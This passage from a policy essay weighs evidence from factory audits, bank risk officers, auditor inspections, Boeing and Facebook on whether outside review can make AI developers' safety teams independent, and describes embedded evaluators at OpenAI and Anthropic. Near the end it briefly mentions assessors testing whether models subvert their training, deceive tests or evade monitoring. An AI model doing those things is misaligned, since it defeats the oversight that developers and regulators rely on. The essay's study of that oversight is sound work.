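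The effect on pollution was smaller. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but that figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

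This is a warning for Illinois, whose law sets no penalty when a safety officer is found to lack real power and requires none of the four changes that Duflo and colleagues tested.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Pay for accuracy may have mattered, since reported pollution jumped when it began at the start of the second year, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Random assignment, for example, would do little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Proposals for pooled funding of AI evaluators usually include only one part of this package. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

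### Risk officers at American banks

The Gujarat experiment did not intervene in how the factories were managed. The best data on internal risk staff come from banks, which had chief risk officers and board risk committees long before AI developers had safety teams.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised risk management. They combined six features into an index, including characteristics of the chief risk officer, the financial expertise of the directors who oversaw risk and how often those directors met. Banks with a high score in 2006, before the financial crisis, held fewer mortgage securities of the kind that later collapsed and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008.

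The 2013 *Journal of Finance* version, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, extends the data to 1995–2010. Banks with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk afterwards and earned a higher return on their assets. Tail risk here is the average loss on a bank's stock on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. This is a reasonable measure because risk managers' main job is to prevent very large losses.

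This is a correlation, because nobody assigned strong risk managers to some banks and weak ones to others. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages. The bank would then do well in a crisis even if the officer had no effect. Causation could also run the other way, if banks that plan to take more risk hire more people to manage it.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out such explanations. They adjusted for size, profitability, the chief executive's incentives and permanent differences between banks, and they used changes at similar banks to predict changes in a bank's own index. These methods remove a lot of possible bias but not all of it, because a board can become more cautious from one year to the next and change both its risk officer and its investments.

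#### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010, allowed a better test of cause and effect because some banks already had the arrangements it required and others had to introduce them. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a separate board risk committee with an independent chair. Banks with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and that committee.

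*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups, using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Risk did not fall further at the banks that the law had forced to create the new posts, as it should have if the posts reduced risk. The paper found weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk. A second comparison, between banks just above and just below the size thresholds, found no effect in either direction.

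Risk fell across the banking industry after Dodd-Frank passed, so other parts of the law, or the recovery from the financial crisis, may have made banks safer.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that the posts might do nothing because banks may treat the requirement as a nuisance and appoint somebody without power, or because the people they appoint may not be good enough to catch serious problems. They also cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. Pernell and colleagues attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to take risks once somebody else is officially in charge of safety. An AI developer's researchers could react to a new safety officer in the same way.

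The study's second comparison covers only banks near the thresholds, so its findings may not apply to the largest banks. Also, the researchers could mostly see from public filings only whether someone had the word "risk" in their title. They couldn't tell whether a chief risk officer reported to the committee or had the right experience.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong a bank's risk management was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether certain posts existed. Both results could be right if a strong risk function reduces losses but a law can't create one by requiring a title. The EU Code's separation rule requires more than a title, but like the Dodd-Frank rule, it lets the company decide how much influence the executive actually has.

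### Inspecting the financial auditors

US-listed companies choose and pay their own auditors. Congress kept that arrangement when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, but it required auditors to give an opinion on a company's internal controls over its accounts. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors' work. An internal-control audit is one of the closest parallels to a compliance review at an AI developer, because the auditor tests both whether procedures work and whether the final numbers are right.

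Companies complained that the first auditing standard made auditors duplicate work and charge too much. The oversight board investigated, agreed, and replaced it with a more flexible standard in 2007. Auditors had meanwhile been reporting fewer and fewer serious weaknesses, and officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, wondered whether companies had improved or auditors had stopped looking. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) cites a finding by Rice and Weber that gives some reason to suspect the auditors. Among companies that later had to correct their accounts, only 32% had disclosed a related weakness in their controls at the time.

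From 2010, the board told its inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. DeFond and Lennox used audits for 2010 to 2013 to calculate the share of each audit firm's inspected audits in which inspectors had found faults with the work on controls. They then looked at whether firms with worse results became more willing to criticise their clients.

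An audit firm with a very good inspection record (the 10th percentile for faults) had a predicted 2.0% chance of giving a client an adverse opinion, compared with 5.2% for a firm with a very bad record (the 90th percentile).

A firm could produce that result by criticising clients at random to please the inspectors. DeFond and Lennox therefore checked which companies received the extra adverse opinions, and found that the opinions went disproportionately to companies whose accounts contained material errors. Audit fees also rose after critical inspections, which suggests that auditors did more work, but the rise was clear only at the larger firms that the board inspects every year.

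This is good evidence that inspections changed how auditors behaved, but it is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Inspectors do not pick audits at random, and the study has no unaffected comparison group because every US firm that audits listed companies can be inspected. The study also measures auditors' opinions rather than fraud or losses prevented.

Some governments have barred the American inspectors from their countries, which makes foreign auditors a rough comparison group. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. Countries that bar inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with DeFond and Lennox's.

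Inspection seems to have made auditors more critical even though clients could still dismiss an auditor who gave them an adverse opinion. This is encouraging for lawmakers who can't change how AI auditors get paid.

#### Inspections inside the audit firms

Large audit firms also inspect their own work, much as an AI developer's internal auditors might. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a study published through the oversight board, found that staff can often predict which audits their firm will inspect and put extra effort into those. The extra effort makes a good rating more likely, but the team returns to its old level of effort after receiving one. So in at least one profession, Homewood and colleagues are right to worry that staff will behave better at review time.

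A bad rating had a more lasting effect. The team worked harder on that client's later audits, but the client's financial reports improved only if the oversight board hadn't found the firm's internal inspection programme deficient. So internal checks seem to work better at firms whose checks have satisfied an outside reviewer. This could be because outside criticism makes firms run their internal checks more rigorously, or because well-run firms are good at both checking their own work and satisfying reviewers.

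### Boeing's delegated safety staff

Boeing's case most closely resembles a frontier developer's safety function. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do some of its work, such as approving designs and inspecting finished aircraft. More than 1,000 employees do this work. They represent the government while doing it, but Boeing pays them and makes decisions about their careers.

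Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee blamed poor technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and weak oversight by the FAA, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). AirInsight's account of the committee's findings says that, in several instances, Boeing employees with delegated authority failed to give the FAA important information about the aircraft. Some had raised concerns inside the company.

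The outside check had also failed. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", so even an engineer who took a concern to the regulator might not have got far.

The FAA later alleged that employees in two delegated units reported to managers outside the approved structure between November 2017 and July 2019. It also alleged that other Boeing managers put undue pressure on delegated staff between September 2018 and May 2019, and again during a 787 inspection in February 2020.

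#### The 2020 reform

Congress responded with a law in December 2020. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member of a delegated unit, according to the text on govinfo. Supervisors at makers of large aircraft break the law if they interfere with a member's work, and the FAA can fine them personally. Members must report interference to an office within the company. That office investigates and sends the report and its findings to the FAA.

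No AI law gives safety staff this much protection against pressure from managers. But the govinfo text defines interference narrowly, as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, and the assignment of other duties that conflict with the delegated work. A manager might punish a troublesome inspector with a small pay rise and a dull assignment without saying anything blatant. The company also investigates its own managers before the FAA learns of the findings.

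In 2021, Boeing itself moved the administration of the delegated units away from its design engineers and business units. In 2022, it appointed an ombudsperson whom members of the delegated units could ask for help.

#### What the expert panel found

The same law required a panel of outside experts to find out whether any of this had worked. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, held over 250 interviews and used seven surveys. Its 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, is perhaps the most useful document on what happens to internal separation after a company announces it.

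The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate and had given staff a clearer message about the independence of delegated members. The panel also thought that the units had enough people and resources for the work.

Boeing managers could still retaliate in less visible ways, through salaries and the rankings used to help decide whom to lay off temporarily. Some members said that their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with the new ones, despite the change "on paper". Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure.

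Employees also distrusted the company's confidential reporting system and doubted that it was anonymous. In some cases, a manager who decided employees' pay and promotions might also investigate a safety report from their own reporting chain.

The panel also looked at executives' pay. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022, so executives who wanted a larger bonus had much more to gain from other performance measures.

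When the panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether the reforms had worked, the company provided none, and the panel concluded that Boeing wasn't actively monitoring the reforms' effects. An AI developer that moves its safety team could avoid this problem by recording from the start how often the team objects to a launch and what happens next. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) says the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

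#### Since the reform

In January 2024, shortly before the review panel finished its work, the cover over an unused door came off a 737 MAX in flight. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight and to ineffective FAA inspections and audits. This was mainly a production failure, so it provides little evidence about whether delegated staff were independent, but it shows that the FAA was still missing problems five years after the crashes.

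A smaller but more relevant case came in September 2025, when the FAA (2025) proposed about $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It found that a Boeing employee had pressured a delegated member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the applicable standards. Such pressure persisted nearly three years after Congress outlawed interference by supervisors, but the regulator found out about it and acted.

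The FAA took back the final safety approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and of each new 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency inspected finished aircraft in alternating weeks. In July 2026, the FAA concluded that their findings were similar and let Boeing resume all of the approvals (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

Comparing the company's results with the regulator's is a sensible way to decide how far to trust an internal function, but it is less demanding than the rechecks in Gujarat. Boeing and the FAA inspected in different weeks, so they would mostly have seen different aircraft, and Boeing's staff presumably knew that the FAA was comparing the results. The transport department's inspector general has since opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft makers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under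 New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

### Facebook's privacy committee

Boeing's delegated staff had no control over who could dismiss them. Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave its privacy staff some protection on this point.

A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years, and the accounting firm PwC did the work. In 2017, PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively. The period it examined included Facebook's discovery that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users.

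Under the 2019 settlement, Facebook paid $5 billion and agreed to a much stricter order, which took effect in 2020. The order required Facebook to create a privacy committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, but he could not dismiss the committee's members on his own. Only the committee could remove the compliance officers who ran the privacy programme. Zuckerberg and those officers had to certify separately to the FTC that the company was complying, and could face personal penalties for a false certification.

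The order also changed the outside assessor's job. The assessor had to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on managers' claims, and had to report to the privacy committee every quarter. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor.

In May 2023, the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied. It alleged that Meta had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app and misrepresented how much user data some app developers could obtain. The assessor had also found several gaps in the privacy programme, which the FTC considered substantial risks to the public.

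Meta disputed the allegations and called the FTC's move "a political stunt". Some of the alleged conduct also dated from before the new order, so not all of it reflects on the new committee. PwC had given Facebook a favourable report in the middle of a scandal, whereas the assessor under the stricter order found problems that the regulator could use. This comparison covers only one company and two assessments, but it is what one would expect if assessors are more useful when they test evidence independently.

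The assessor's findings alone evidently didn't solve the problem, because the FTC proposed to go further. Under its proposal, Meta could not launch a new or changed product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order. This would have given an outside assessor the power to delay launches, which most AI safety staff lack.

### Compliance officers and auditors at online platforms

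The EU's Digital Services Act combines internal separation with outside audits. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 41, each must have a compliance function that is independent of its operational work. The head of that function must be a senior manager who reports directly to the company's top management body, and nobody can remove them without that body's approval.

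Under Article 37, the company must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the company related consulting services in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the next 12. No auditor can do the job for more than ten years in a row. The audit covers Article 41, so an outsider has to check every year whether the compliance function meets the law. Neither Illinois's law nor the EU's AI Code requires such a check as directly.

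Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Auditors grade compliance with each legal duty as positive, positive with comments or negative. Several of the largest platforms received negative grades on some duties, so the auditors were willing to criticise clients who had chosen and paid them. A company must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and explain any it rejects, and regulators can follow up on those responses.

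These grades are a poor measure of whether platforms became safer. The law requires companies to assess and reduce broad dangers, such as harm to children or elections, but there is no agreed standard for how much reduction is enough, so auditors had to judge that with little precedent. There was also no comparison group of similar platforms exempt from the rules, so a change in the grades from one year to the next could reflect better compliance, a different auditor or a different reading of the law.

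The European Commission has also relied on its own investigations. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from a case that began in 2023, before any platform had published an audit report.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

There are very few frontier developers. Duflo and colleagues could compare hundreds of factories, while the EU Code's safety chapter covers at most about 15 companies. If a regulator assigned auditors to half of them at random, one unusual company could decide the result. Random assignment also works best with many auditors who have no special ties to a client, and only a handful of firms can examine a frontier developer. But having so few developers makes close supervision cheaper than in Gujarat, where the regulator oversees about 20,000 plants.

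AI auditors also lack settled standards. Financial auditors had far more experience than AI auditors do, and they still had to replace their first standard for internal controls within a few years. Gujarat's limit for suspended particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an engineer with the right equipment could discover within days that an auditor had lied. There is no comparable way to measure whether a risk argument is adequate. The lesson from Gujarat applies best to the parts of an AI audit that are easier to recheck. A second team could count the sign-offs again, rerun a test on the same version of a model or ask the same employees whether anyone had overruled them.

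Catastrophic harm is also rare, fortunately, and this makes it very hard to learn from outcomes. Suppose that each of ten companies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. One would expect a catastrophe about once a century:

10 × 1/1,000 = 1/100 per year

If a reform cut the risk of a catastrophe from one per century to one every two centuries, nobody could detect the difference within a useful time. Banks lose money every year and factories pollute every day, so researchers studying those industries had plenty of outcomes to count. For AI, they would have to count earlier signs of trouble, such as skipped tests, safeguards that were switched off, or objections that executives overruled. These are imperfect substitutes, because a company could improve on all of them and still miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

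Finally, AI developers change faster than any of these industries. Banks had almost five years to comply with Dodd-Frank's rules on risk officers. About two years after Boeing reorganised its engineers, they were still working under their old supervisors. At the current pace, a frontier developer would make six or seven major releases in that time.

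## Can outside scrutiny make internal separation real?

Boeing's managers quietly punished safety staff even after a reorganisation meant to protect them. In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest once factories stopped choosing and paying them. Either could happen at a frontier developer, depending largely on how executives behave when they know someone will check.

### How scrutiny could help safety staff

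A mandate makes it harder to abolish a safety post quietly. A chief executive can scrap an informal risk committee quickly. If the committee appears in the company's published framework, California requires the company to justify the change publicly, and a signatory to the EU Code must tell the AI Office. The chief executive can still scrap the committee, but the company has to give a written reason that employees and officials will read.

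Sceptics reply that this protects an officer's post but not their influence, and they can point to OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026. This is fair, but an officer with a secure post can at least keep objecting.

Managers may also write things down differently if they expect an outsider to read them. A manager can easily overrule a colleague in a corridor. If the company has to keep a dated record, the manager needs a reason that will still look sensible a year later, and some will prefer to give the colleague the extra week. Others will phone instead, or copy in a lawyer so that the company can try to keep the exchange confidential. A reviewer can make this harder by asking everyone who advised on a launch to sign a statement of whether they objected, and by treating a missing statement as a failure, because an employee would then have to lie in writing to hide a disagreement.

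Finally, an outsider can tell the board what executives have left out. Around the release of its o1 model, OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief the Safety and Security Committee on safety tests for major releases. But those leaders may want the launch to go ahead. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is due to begin a six-week assessment inside OpenAI in early December 2026. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the committee will receive the lab's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly.

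The directors may still side with the executives. But once they have heard an objection, they share responsibility for the decision, which gives them a reason to ask for a better justification than the need to launch.

### How scrutiny could become a ritual

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, makes the classic case against auditing. It argues that auditors often check an organisation's system of control instead of the work itself, because the system is easier to check, and that organisations then reshape themselves to produce what auditors can check. At an AI developer, an auditor can easily verify a log of sign-offs but will struggle to tell whether a tester and a product manager argued frankly. A company preparing for an audit might therefore put a lot of effort into the log without doing anything to encourage frank disagreement.

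The best reply to Power's criticism is that it applies much less to an auditor who repeats some of the work. An auditor who reruns a test, or asks randomly chosen testers what happened before a launch, isn't relying on the company's paperwork. These audits are more expensive and intrusive, so companies that can choose their auditor have a reason to avoid them.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied a similar problem in American employment law. Congress banned job discrimination in 1964 but left it unclear what employers had to do. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman describes how companies responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Some of these measures worked and others were symbolic. Judges increasingly accepted the existence of such measures as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, often without asking whether they worked, so companies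 in effect helped define what counted as compliance.

An earlier study, *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011), found that judges were most likely to defer in this way when a case depended on something they could not observe directly. A safety team's independence is also hard to observe, and the EU Code makes the same mistake more likely by presuming that its model arrangement is enough. A busy official might accept an organisation chart without checking further.

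However, other research on the same field of law suggests that some formal structures have an effect. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared the results of different diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces. Training managers and grading them on diversity did least to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making particular people or committees responsible for progress did most, and it also made the other programmes work better. This is a correlation, and employers that cared more may have chosen the stronger measures. The finding also contrasts with the Dodd-Frank results, where compulsory risk officers made no clear difference. This may be because a diversity manager can count promotions every year, but nobody can count the disasters a risk officer prevented.

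Companies can also weaken their promises before a reviewer arrives. Defenders of flexible frameworks argue that nobody knows the right rules yet, and that a company stuck with a bad test will waste its safety staff's time. This justifies letting companies revise their frameworks, but not letting the same executives decide alone. An outsider could review each weakening before it takes effect.

A favourable audit report may do the most damage inside the company. Suppose the head of safety evaluation tells directors that a launch is too rushed, and the chief executive replies that the auditors found no problems in their last review. The auditors may have checked only whether people signed forms, but directors without technical knowledge will find it easier to trust a signed report than a worried employee. PwC's favourable report on Facebook's privacy controls shows that such trust can be badly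 misplaced.

Defenders of audits can fairly answer that a board without a report would have to rely on the chief executive's word. An auditor can reduce the danger by giving, along with the overall grade, a list of every objection that executives overruled during the year. Directors would then have to discuss the objections themselves.

### One launch under four arrangements

In this invented example, a company plans to release its most capable model on 1 March 2028. On 21 February, the head of safety evaluation asks for a two-week delay so that her team can repeat its test of whether the model can carry out a long cyberattack unaided. The team has had 12 working days for the test, and the model's scores have varied a lot between runs. A rival is about to launch, so the chief executive refuses on the same day. Nobody has broken a rule, because the company's framework requires the test but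 doesn't specify how long it should last, and it gives the chief executive the final decision.

| Outside scrutiny | What goes on file | Who learns of the refusal, and when |
|---|---|---|
| None | Her written request, and perhaps no written answer | The people in the meeting, that day; the board only if somebody tells it |
| EU Code | Also a record of key decisions, and a Model Report on why the risk is acceptable | The executive who monitors risk, probably within days; the AI Office only if it asks or an employee reports it |
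| Yearly Illinois audit | Also a summary of the risk assessment, published at launch, and eventually the auditor's report | The auditor, in about November 2028; the public by 14 February 2029, if the auditor includes it |
| A reviewer permanently inside the company | Also the reviewer's own notes from the time | The reviewer, on 21 February; the board by 24 February |

Without outside scrutiny, the head of evaluation can only persuade, leak or resign. Everyone will probably forget her request if the launch goes well. Investigators may find her message if the launch goes badly and the company hasn't deleted it.

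The EU Code gives her a better argument. The delay she wants would bring her total from 12 working days to 22, just over the Code's minimum guideline of 20. She can warn the chief executive that the AI Office may ask why the company stopped at 12, and this might change his mind. But if he launches anyway, the company can give the office an accurate Model Report that omits her objection, and officials with many other documents to read may never ask about it.

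An Illinois auditor has a good chance of finding her written request, which is clearly relevant to the required assessment of how the company empowers senior staff. But the assessment comes very late. If the auditor delivers the report on 15 January 2029, the company has until 14 February to publish it, which is 350 days after the launch. At its current pace, the company will have launched three more models by then. The auditor would also have to report that the company substantially complied, because its framework let the chief executive decide.

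The text from the Illinois General Assembly includes one faster way for information to reach the state. A large developer must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of its models, normally every three months. If the company's engineers were already using the new model, a summary might mention the variable test scores. But the company writes the summary, and the requirement doesn't cover disagreements among staff.

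Only the permanent reviewer could plausibly affect this launch. A reviewer who hears of the request on 21 February can ask the chief executive for his reasons the next day and go to a board committee on 24 February, six days before the release. That works only if the reviewer may talk to her freely, has a right to approach the board and doesn't need the chief executive's goodwill to keep the job.

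The head of evaluation could also be wrong. Her extra tests might show nothing, and a delay hurts customers as well as shareholders. Directors who hear both sides may reasonably agree with the chief executive. Outside scrutiny would still have helped if someone whose bonus did not depend on the 1 March date had considered her evidence in time.

### What reviewers inside the companies can do so far

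In late 2026, several developers began to let outside reviewers work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for every frontier developer to do so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that reviewers have "ongoing, employee-like access" and verify whether companies keep their safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised similar access.

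Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an outsider who tests only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

Anthropic now gives a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier reviews, whose publication Anthropic could block entirely. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees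 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announces assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes refusals more embarrassing. OpenAI pays for the computing power but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

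Apollo Research's terms are the most relevant to the invented launch. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI has approved a list of employees they can talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. An employee who is not on the list would therefore have to let management know that she wanted to complain about it.

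Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible in that an employee may be mistaken and OpenAI should have a chance to check. But in the invented launch, Apollo's ability to report the head of evaluation's request would depend heavily on whether she had put it in writing and whether the reviewers could find it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might look for such a request.

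OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably concludes that people should welcome the programme but recognise that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Outside reviews are also limited by what they examine, though this gets less notice. OpenAI's assessors will study whether models try to subvert their training, whether tests detect deception and whether monitoring catches misbehaviour. Their published assignments don't include checking how executives respond when safety staff object. Amodei's September proposal did cover adherence to safety commitments, which would bring reviewers much closer to that question.

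### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Reviewers inside a company will learn little if employees think talking to them is dangerous. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 made this a practical concern.

On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

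OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said they had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

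The three researchers each report a different explanation from OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put it in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

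In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the executive had delegated access to Wang for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. They say she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and he says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three also deny leaking information for a press article about one of OpenAI's models.

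Public evidence shows that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the investigation of its most embarrassing incident, and that it had not published specific reasons. The evidence doesn't show whether they broke a policy or whether their contact with METR was the real reason. METR could describe its side of the conversations with Korbak, but it declined to comment to NPR.

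The two accounts conflict most directly over how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation. Someone with access could settle much of this by comparing dated versions of the policies with the messages in question. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the recipients of the researchers' letter, could commission that comparison and publish the result without the messages.

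The researchers had feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but METR is one of the November assessors. They also feared that auditors would get much more limited access. The November terms are narrow, though there is no evidence that the dismissals caused this.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, its silence about the reasons creates a problem for future reviewers, because employees who have to guess which conversations with METR are acceptable will probably have fewer of them. Wang told her former colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing its rules for contact with outside reviewers, one of the researchers' requests. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations.

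### Who may a safety employee talk to?

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report wrongdoing to particular recipients. A private reviewer is seldom one of them.

| Rule | Whom an employee can tell | Does it cover a private reviewer such as METR? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and California AI laws | State or federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Not expressly |
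| EU Code, Measure 8.3 | Authorities | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Internal channels, authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Only if the company has authorised the reviewer to run an internal channel, or possibly if the conditions for public disclosure apply |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Internal channels and government agencies | Its published summary doesn't mention private reviewers |

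The gap in Illinois is especially awkward because the state will require companies to hire an auditor but does not list the auditor among the protected recipients. Suppose the head of evaluation tells the Illinois auditor about the refused delay, and the company then demotes her. She might have a claim under another employment law, but the AI act's protection doesn't clearly apply. Legislators could fix this by adding the auditor to the list.

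OpenAI says its policy bars retaliation against employees who raise concerns and confirms their right to contact agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. The company has also run an anonymous phone line since April 2024. It isn't clear that any of this would have helped Korbak. By his account, he was doing an assigned job, not reporting wrongdoing, and the disagreement was over how he did it.

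A contract could protect these everyday conversations better than whistleblower law. It could allow safety staff to discuss anything within the review's scope, require the reviewer to keep what they learn confidential, and require the company to show its evidence to a board committee before disciplining anyone over what they told the reviewer. The company could still punish an employee who sold secrets or sent a reviewer unrelated personal data.

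### Proposals for stronger scrutiny

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went beyond voluntary access and called for legislation. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier developers. He would also let the government block risky training, and would have companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

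The company can end the present arrangements, a weakness that a law could correct. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few people and Anthropic can revoke any power it has. He also questions its independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a financial auditor with similar personal ties might have to withdraw.

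Replacing METR would not be simple, since people with the right skills tend to know one another. A statute could instead limit the influence of those ties by rotating evaluators, barring them from reviewing close friends and partners, and letting a regulator decide when access ends. The waiting period would also make it easier for the invented company's head of evaluation to get two more weeks, because the law would already require everyone to wait.

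Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but even they can come to adopt the bank's point of view. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim reviewed supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and heard from staff that some examiners had become too deferential to the banks where they worked. Embedded evaluators may likewise find it hard to accuse engineers of recklessness after sharing an office with them for a year.

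#### Direct access to safety staff

Letting reviewers talk to safety staff without the company's permission would cost the company little money and would make a review more independent than most additional documents would. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Employees know which tests their colleagues distrust and which results someone explained away.

Companies legitimately worry about trade secrets, but they can address this by screening the reviewers instead of the employees. Reviewers should also choose some interviewees at random, because a manager can guess who complained if reviewers speak only to people who approach them. Interviewing 20 people a month would make an employee with a grievance harder to identify.

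#### Approval before a head of safety is removed

Another option is to require a regulator's approval before a company removes its head of safety. The Facebook order and the EU's rules for large platforms left similar decisions to bodies inside the companies. A regulator would have less of a stake in the company's commercial success.

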